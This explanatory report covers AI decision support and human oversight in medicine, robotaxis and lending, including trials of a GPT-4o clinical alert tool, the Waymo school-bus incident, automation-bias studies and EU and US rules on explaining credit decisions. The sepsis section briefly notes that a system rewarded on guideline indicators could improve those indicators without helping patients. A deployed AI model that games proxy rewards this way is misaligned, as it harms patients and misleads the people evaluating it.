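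It is also hard to show from old records that the learned treatment policy is better than the doctors'. The obvious method is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have recommended, and see how those patients fared. Over 72 hours, doctors make 18 treatment decisions, one every four hours. Even if they matched each recommendation 80% of the time, independently of the other matches, only about 180 of 10,000 patients would match throughout. Statistical methods can reweight the partial matches, but a few unusual patients may then determine the result. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, call this a severe challenge for the whole field.

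The patients whose doses matched the recommendations may also differ from the rest. Komorowski's team found that mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones. This could be because the recommendations were good, but doctors also often give unusual doses because a patient is unusually ill or isn't responding to treatment, and such patients would die more often even if the recommendations were worthless.

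Later work has mostly changed the reward or the algorithm. Yu and Huang added factors linked to death and indicators from treatment guidelines to the reward, so that the system gets feedback before the patient survives or dies. This makes learning easier, but it brings back the risk that the system improves the indicators without helping the patient. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, replaced the original system's core algorithm. Both teams tested their systems on past records. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* describes the usefulness of a separate system for choosing fluid doses as limited by the same lack of prospective studies. None of these projects provided the evidence a hospital would need, a comparison of patients whose doctors saw the recommendations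 with patients whose doctors didn't.

### Language models in live care

Language models have been tested this way. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship. Its software, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officer's notes during the visit. An earlier version ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits.

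The current version runs automatically whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. It sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the decision or keep it.

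Penda set the threshold for interrupting through written instructions and examples rather than a probability, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because an officer can't safely make a diagnosis without them. Penda relaxed the rule for incomplete medical histories after early tests produced too many red alerts. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have required too much change in how the clinics worked.

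Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. It also chose a fast model over ones that reason for longer, because late advice is of little use.

Without a probability, nobody can check the threshold's calibration in the usual way. Korom and colleagues instead compared the final colour with the judgement of independent doctors. The doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The colours are therefore informative, but an officer who takes green to mean that the treatment is right will be wrong about a third of the time. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

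The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, with half the officers in each clinic randomly assigned to use the tool. Doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. During the main period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, and treatment errors were 13% less common. The published figures imply that treatment errors still occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it. In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

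OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. The doctors rated what officers wrote down, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes. The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, which adds noise but shouldn't favour either group.

In the first month, the officers largely ignored the red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then coached the officers and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. This probably improved care, but it also put pressure on officers to meet GPT-4o's criteria, since the model determined whether an alert counted as resolved.

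Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a stricter trial between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome, treatment failure, included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range of uncertainty was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

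The adjustment reversed the direction of the result. Because the trial randomized officers, the patients at individual clinics were unevenly divided between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. If such a clinic has sicker patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

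The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Most primary care patients recover within two weeks even with imperfect treatment, so averting an error helps patients less, on average, than the error counts suggest. A hospital that counted every averted error as a full benefit would set its alarms to go off too often.

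The notes did improve. A panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified only 28% of the time, so the officers probably disregarded a good deal of sound advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

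Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Penda's designers had ranked that alert below the level that forces an officer to stop, so Njeri could have ignored it, and a two-week follow-up might not have recorded the mistake.

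## Human review of automated decisions

Njeri could check the alert about the boy's heart by listening to his chest. Most people who review automated decisions have less to go on. A remote assistance agent at a robotaxi company sees nothing of a trip until the car's software sends a question, and after answering it moves on to a question from another car. Some agents also deal with emergencies. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A loan officer sees an application and its score, and at many lenders may approve someone below the cut-off (a low-side override) or refuse someone above it (a high-side override). Clinicians usually see the patient as well as the advice, and they remain responsible for the decision even if they follow the advice.

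### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs information, time, skill, authority and a reason to disagree. The information has to go beyond the system's output, because a loan officer who sees only a score of 580 can't tell whether it reflects missed payments or a mix-up with a stranger's file. A doctor with two minutes per patient may have the full record but no time to read it. Authority means the reviewer can change the outcome without first persuading a manager.

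Reviewers need a reason to disagree with an automated decision, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital makes doctors write a justification whenever they override a tool, lets them accept its advice with one click, and investigates only the overrides that turn out badly. Doctors are then safer accepting the advice, even when it is worse for the patient. People who rarely see an error also stop expecting one, which may partly explain why Uber's safety driver was looking at her phone.

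Even a capable reviewer can make results worse. Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

A reviewer might correct half of all errors and overturn 5% of correct outputs. If the system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, this reviewer fixes ten and spoils four. If it is wrong in only two, the same reviewer fixes one and spoils about five. (Where one kind of error does more harm, each side of the formula needs a weight, as in the threshold rule.) So as a system improves, its reviewers have to be more selective about when they step in, while getting less practice at spotting its mistakes.

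### The answer "No" in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic on both sides had to wait. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB. Three cars on the bus's side of the road then passed it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed, and there was no collision.

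The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain the agent's answer. The agent had enough authority, since the car acted on the answer, and the morning was clear and light. The remaining possible explanations are that the agent lacked information, time or skill. A strobe is dark for part of each cycle, so someone glancing at a short clip could miss it, although the stop arms should still have been visible.

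The car was behaving correctly before the agent answered. Waymo describes such answers as advice that the software can use or reject (*Advice, not control*, 2026). The software can reject a suggested path, for example, if the car's sensors detect a cyclist riding into it. But it asks whether a bus's signals are active because it is unsure, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply, and the agent's "No" therefore decided whether the car stayed.

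One agent's answer may not be enough to justify passing the bus. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software puts the chance that the signals are on at 50%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. If an agent answers "No", there is still a 1% chance that the signals are on. If one in 1,000 illegal passes hits a child, driving on carries a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit from the first section. A second agent who agreed would reduce the risk to about one in ten million, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which they might not if they were looking at the same poor picture. Waiting until the bus moves off avoids the problem and takes about a minute.

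### What companies disclose about remote staff

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. His office published the results in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The inquiry was his own rather than a committee's, and it relied on what the companies chose to tell him.

None of the seven would disclose how often their staff intervene. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. Waymo argued in its letter to the senator that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the software resolves most questions itself before an agent replies. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the two figures that would be most useful after Austin, which are how many of the agents' answers the cars acted on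 and how many of those were wrong.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines, where the company requires a local driving licence and trains agents in the road rules of the American cities they serve. No other company in the inquiry used staff overseas. The senator's office considers overseas staffing a serious risk, partly because messages typically take 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 within the United States. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a question about a stationary bus, but it would matter much more for driving a car remotely, which Tesla lets its staff do at up to 10 mph. The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

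All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites Austin as a reason to doubt this. It also found no federal standards for remote assistance. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no remote assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Protecting against a confident wrong answer requires a separate safeguard.

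### What happens when the advice is wrong

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers have run the most experiments on it in medicine, because they can plant errors in test cases there without harming anyone.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

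| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures overstate the danger in practice. In a review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The gap also combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice, because every reading came with a suggestion.

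A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared the same readers with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23.3% clear with AI, down from 63.3% without it. Very experienced readers' results were the same with and without AI. Thirty readings per group are too few to establish how much experience protects against automation bias, but the results suggest that the protection varies by task.

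Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested biased AI advice and a common remedy for it in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). To test the remedy, the researchers also showed half the clinicians a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction.

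| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured against an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, which should have revealed the bias. With the heat maps, the loss in accuracy was about two percentage points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

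These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often a model can be biased before it does more harm than good. If a share q of predictions is biased in this way, the average effect without heat maps is positive only while 2.9 × (1 − q) is greater than 11.3 × q, or q is below about 20%. Many models would meet that condition. But even when the average effect is positive, the harm would fall on the patients the model is biased about, such as an 85-year-old woman whose heart failure the software misclassifies as pneumonia.

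Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases, and around 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

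Some errors appear only in the final recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, trainee radiologists followed a mistaken AI estimate and recommended the wrong next step in 19.4% of the breast imaging cases they had categorised correctly. A hospital that audited only the categories would miss these errors.

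Automated systems can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of certain cancers unaided but only 39% when an AI system had failed to mark them. He also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from software. Automation bias may therefore be partly ordinary deference to advice, though software can give the same wrong advice to thousands of people at once.

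### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Reviewers also have to keep the ability to work without the system. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

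The study attracted wide attention and several replies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They proposed measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń's team replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. Procedures weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients or the season might have differed between them.

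Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested the idea directly in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

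| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, and that neither group was significantly better or worse after it was turned off. This makes a large, general loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the size of the Polish drop, though the two studies counted different things.

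In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert noted that some people would not care about such a loss so long as the combination finds more cancer, while others would worry about a biased system repeating its mistakes on a huge scale with nobody able to notice.

### When people and machines do better together

The best evidence for combining software with human review comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomized about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other, software first scored each image for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Sánchez reports that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under normal reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more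 common in the software group. The trial didn't measure deaths, so some of the extra cancers may have been ones that would never have caused harm.

A person working with a model can also perform worse than the model alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. His untested explanation is that checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image at a glance.

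In lending, the results of human review depend on what the loan officer knows and how the lender pays the officer. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams describe a randomized experiment at a US car-loan company in which an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters' loans and defaulted less often. But in *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) found that firms selling on credit made better credit decisions if they were randomly assigned a slider for adjusting a model's recommendation than if they were not. A supplier may know things about a customer that aren't in the credit file.

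Staff can keep some discretion even when an automated score makes the decision. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied more than 240,000 applications to a European bank where the score alone determined who got a loan. The bank paid its loan officers by volume, and when an applicant failed, officers often changed the inputs and ran the score again.

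Lenders can check their low-side overrides by counting how many of the borrowers default. With the profit of $300 and loss of $4,700 used earlier, suppose officers approve 200 people whose predicted risk is 10%, above the 6% cut-off. If 20 default, as predicted, the bank loses $40,000 on these loans. If only eight default, it gains $20,000, and the officers evidently used information that the model lacked. High-side overrides are harder to judge, because someone the officer refused leaves no repayment record. Prejudice could also do the most damage unnoticed in these refusals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the recommendations of automated underwriting systems to study US lenders' final decisions. After accounting for recorded risk, they found gaps of one to two percentage points between racial groups' refusal rates, and they attributed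 at least part of these gaps to risk factors missing from their data.

### How advice becomes the decision

A company can describe a score as advisory even if its staff almost always follow it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organisations to make fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but an organisation that relies on an exception must usually offer human intervention. For years, credit bureaus could argue that the rule did not cover them because they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions.

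The EU Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the bureau described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

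The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to question a bank that didn't know how the score worked, while the bureau that did know would owe her much less. Their test depends on what the lender does with a score, whatever the contract calls it. The judges left open how strongly the lender must rely on the score. A bank that departs from one score in 500 plainly draws strongly on the scores, but a bank that departs from one in ten is harder to classify. Under guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, a reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review doesn't count.

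The same question arises in medical insurance. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth Group in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing-home care, and that managers disciplined staff who didn't keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the allegation is true, reviewers had almost no authority to depart from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies it and says that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

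The plaintiffs also allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appeals that patients won. That share doesn't support the claim, because by the plaintiffs' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct.

On February 13, 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, because UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true, so the ruling didn't establish that they were. In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee found that the insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating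 more of its reviews. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't establish what nH Predict contributed to the increase.

### Can a rule requiring human review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms, and raises two objections. The first is that the evidence shows people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They miss the algorithm's errors and override it in the wrong cases. The second is that the policies still reassure people. An agency can justify adopting a flawed or contested system by saying that a person will check it, and when the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Similarly, after the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not the company.

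Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that any human review they rely on works in practice. The public could then examine and reject the plan. Private lenders and hospitals have no equivalent of this public review, so his proposal fits those sectors less well.

The main reply is that organisations can design and test human review like any other safety measure. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for designing oversight on the assumption that overseers are fallible. A trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one such design. In it, 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half the doctors also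 saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each suggestion, based on the combined ratings of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The signal would fail where all three models shared the mistake, and errors are rarer in practice than in the trial. Still, the trial measured whether this form of review worked, which most organisations never do. Airports, by contrast, routinely test their baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they see.

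Green himself asks for this kind of evidence, so he and his critics disagree mainly about what to do until it exists. He would keep the system out of use. His critics can answer that waiting does harm too, because the women in the Swedish trial would have had fewer cancers found if everyone had waited for certainty. That argument is stronger for a tool that marks spots on an image than for one that ends payment for a nursing home.

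Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses part of Green's criticism. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring and many medical tools. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

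Together, the two Articles cover information, skill and authority. They mention support for reviewers but set no minimum time per case, and they don't address whether an employee has any reason to disagree with the system. Knowing about a system's faults also seems to help reviewers little, judging by the Pakistani doctors, who had spent 20 hours learning about a chatbot's faults. Article 14 is most specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it. For a credit score or a diagnosis, one reviewer is enough, and the Article doesn't specify what share of errors the reviewer must catch.

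## Explanations and the right to contest a decision

A borrower who is refused credit may know something that no reviewer does, for example that a debt on the file belongs to a stranger with the same name. An explanation helps the borrower find such an error or, if the data are right, work out what to change before applying again. A doctor needs an explanation to judge whether to rely on a tool's output for a particular patient. The borrower mainly needs to know which facts affected the decision, while the doctor also needs to know what the tool predicts and which patients its developers tested it on.

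### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

Once a US lender has the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains.

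The regulation's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal one. A lender whose model counted the age of the applicant's car, for example, has to name that factor even if the applicant can't see the connection with repaying a loan. If the application passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help.

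The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted, so it can simply give "length of residence" as a reason. An applicant can't tell from that phrase whether the lender considers two years too short or has recorded two months by mistake.

### Compared with whom?

To find the principal reasons, a lender can split the applicant's score into contributions from each factor and report the largest. With a simple scorecard, the lender only has to calculate the difference between the applicant's points and those of a reference group for each factor. The CFPB accepts two reference groups, all applicants and those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

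The table gives invented figures for an applicant with a score of 600, where the cut-off is 613 and everyone starts with 555 points.

| Factor | Refused applicant | All applicants (average) | Barely approved (average) | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against barely approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 30 | 13 | **20** | 3 |
| Card balances | 15 | 25 | 29 | 10 | **14** |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 18 | 5 | −2 |
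| Total score | 600 | 635 | 615 | 35 | 15 |

This person's main problem is late payments when compared with all applicants, but card balances when compared with those who barely passed, who also tend to have late payments but make up for them with low balances. Both explanations are accurate, but they suggest different remedies. Lowering the card balances to the barely approved group's level would raise the score to 614, enough to pass, and might take a few months. An average payment record would also be enough, but late payments stay on a credit file for years.

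A notice with two reasons would name both factors under either method. But the lender doesn't have to state how large each shortfall is, so the applicant wouldn't learn that one is more than four times the other when measured against the barely approved group.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for comparing a refused applicant with a reference point close to the cut-off for approval. A refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and Congress intended the notice partly to show people where they fell short. A comparison with applicants far above the cut-off serves that purpose less well.

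### When factors work together

Subtraction isn't enough for a machine-learning model in which the effect of one factor depends on another. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for such models. The bank later sought a patent on it. The method starts from an approved applicant's profile and switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value, recording how much the predicted risk rises at each step. Because the order of the switches can matter, it averages each factor's effect over every possible order. These averages add up to the whole difference in predicted risk between the two applicants.

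Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which averaging a factor's contribution over all possible orders hides useful information. A short credit history and high card balances together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. In half of the possible orders, the history comes before the balances, so it adds nothing and the balances add 4. The reverse happens in the other half, so each factor's average contribution is 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore name missed payments and inquiries, even though lowering the balances alone would reduce the log-odds by 4, more than removing either of the named factors.

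Yet correcting the card balances alone would remove the full 4 and divide the odds of default by about 55, while correcting the missed payments would divide them by about 20. If the lender had the wrong card balance on file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would include the card balance here, but many models use far more than four factors.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has a recent bankruptcy, an unpaid tax bill or both. For someone with both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason.

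### How often do explanations disagree?

A lender can test which explanation best matches the model, but the tests can also disagree. One common test keeps only the named factors and checks whether the model still gives the same output. Another removes the named factors and checks whether the output changes. For the applicant with the bankruptcy and the tax bill, an explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the first test, because the bankruptcy alone triggers the penalty. It fails the second, because the tax bill would still trigger the penalty.

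Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into disagreement between explanation methods. The interviews suggest that the problem is common, but they don't measure how often a different method would change the stated reasons for a loan refusal. A lender could try several methods, choose the reasons least likely to provoke a complaint, and defend each of them as accurate.

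### After the 2025 withdrawals

In a 2022 circular on these duties, the CFPB confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate, specific reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned that vague or overly broad reasons don't comply, including when a model uses data not normally in a credit file. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

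The duties remain, because the withdrawals changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation (NCLC, 2025). The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B also left the notice requirements unchanged. The official interpretation has no exception for complex models, so a lender still can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. But the bureau has said it won't prioritize enforcing withdrawn guidance, so it is probably less likely than before to act against a lender that gives vague reasons.

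### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court in Vienna had asked how much Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to disclose about the assessment. While that question was pending, the SCHUFA ruling established that such an assessment can itself be an automated decision.

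In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (summarized in Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*). The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

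An applicant who received the scorecard formulas from earlier, for example, would still need the weights, their own data and some mathematics to find out that one late payment lowered their score by 22 points. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which a US lender doesn't have to do. With that explanation, the applicant in the table could learn that lower card balances would have added 14 points when they needed 13.

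An EU-style explanation might also have helped people affected by Equifax's wrong date. If it had listed the values the model used, an applicant could have compared them with their credit report, which was correct, and seen that they didn't match.

Dun & Bradstreet objected that some of the information was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The court ruled out such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This prevents companies from avoiding all questions by calling their models secret, while keeping competitors from obtaining a whole model by applying as customers.

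The procedure can be slow. The Vienna court referred its questions in February 2022, so the customer waited three years for a ruling on the refusal of a phone contract. Later cases should move faster now that the general question is settled, but they still depend on someone bringing a claim. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

### A label for clinical software

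Explaining individual predictions to clinicians has worked less well than its supporters hoped, as the experiment with heat maps showed. In January 2024, ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, issued a rule known as HTI-1 that instead required information about the tool as a whole. The rule covered predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified electronic health record software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), its definition of such tools includes any that learn relationships from example data to support decisions. The rule reached most US hospitals, since 96% reported having a certified system in 2021.

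From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered each tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

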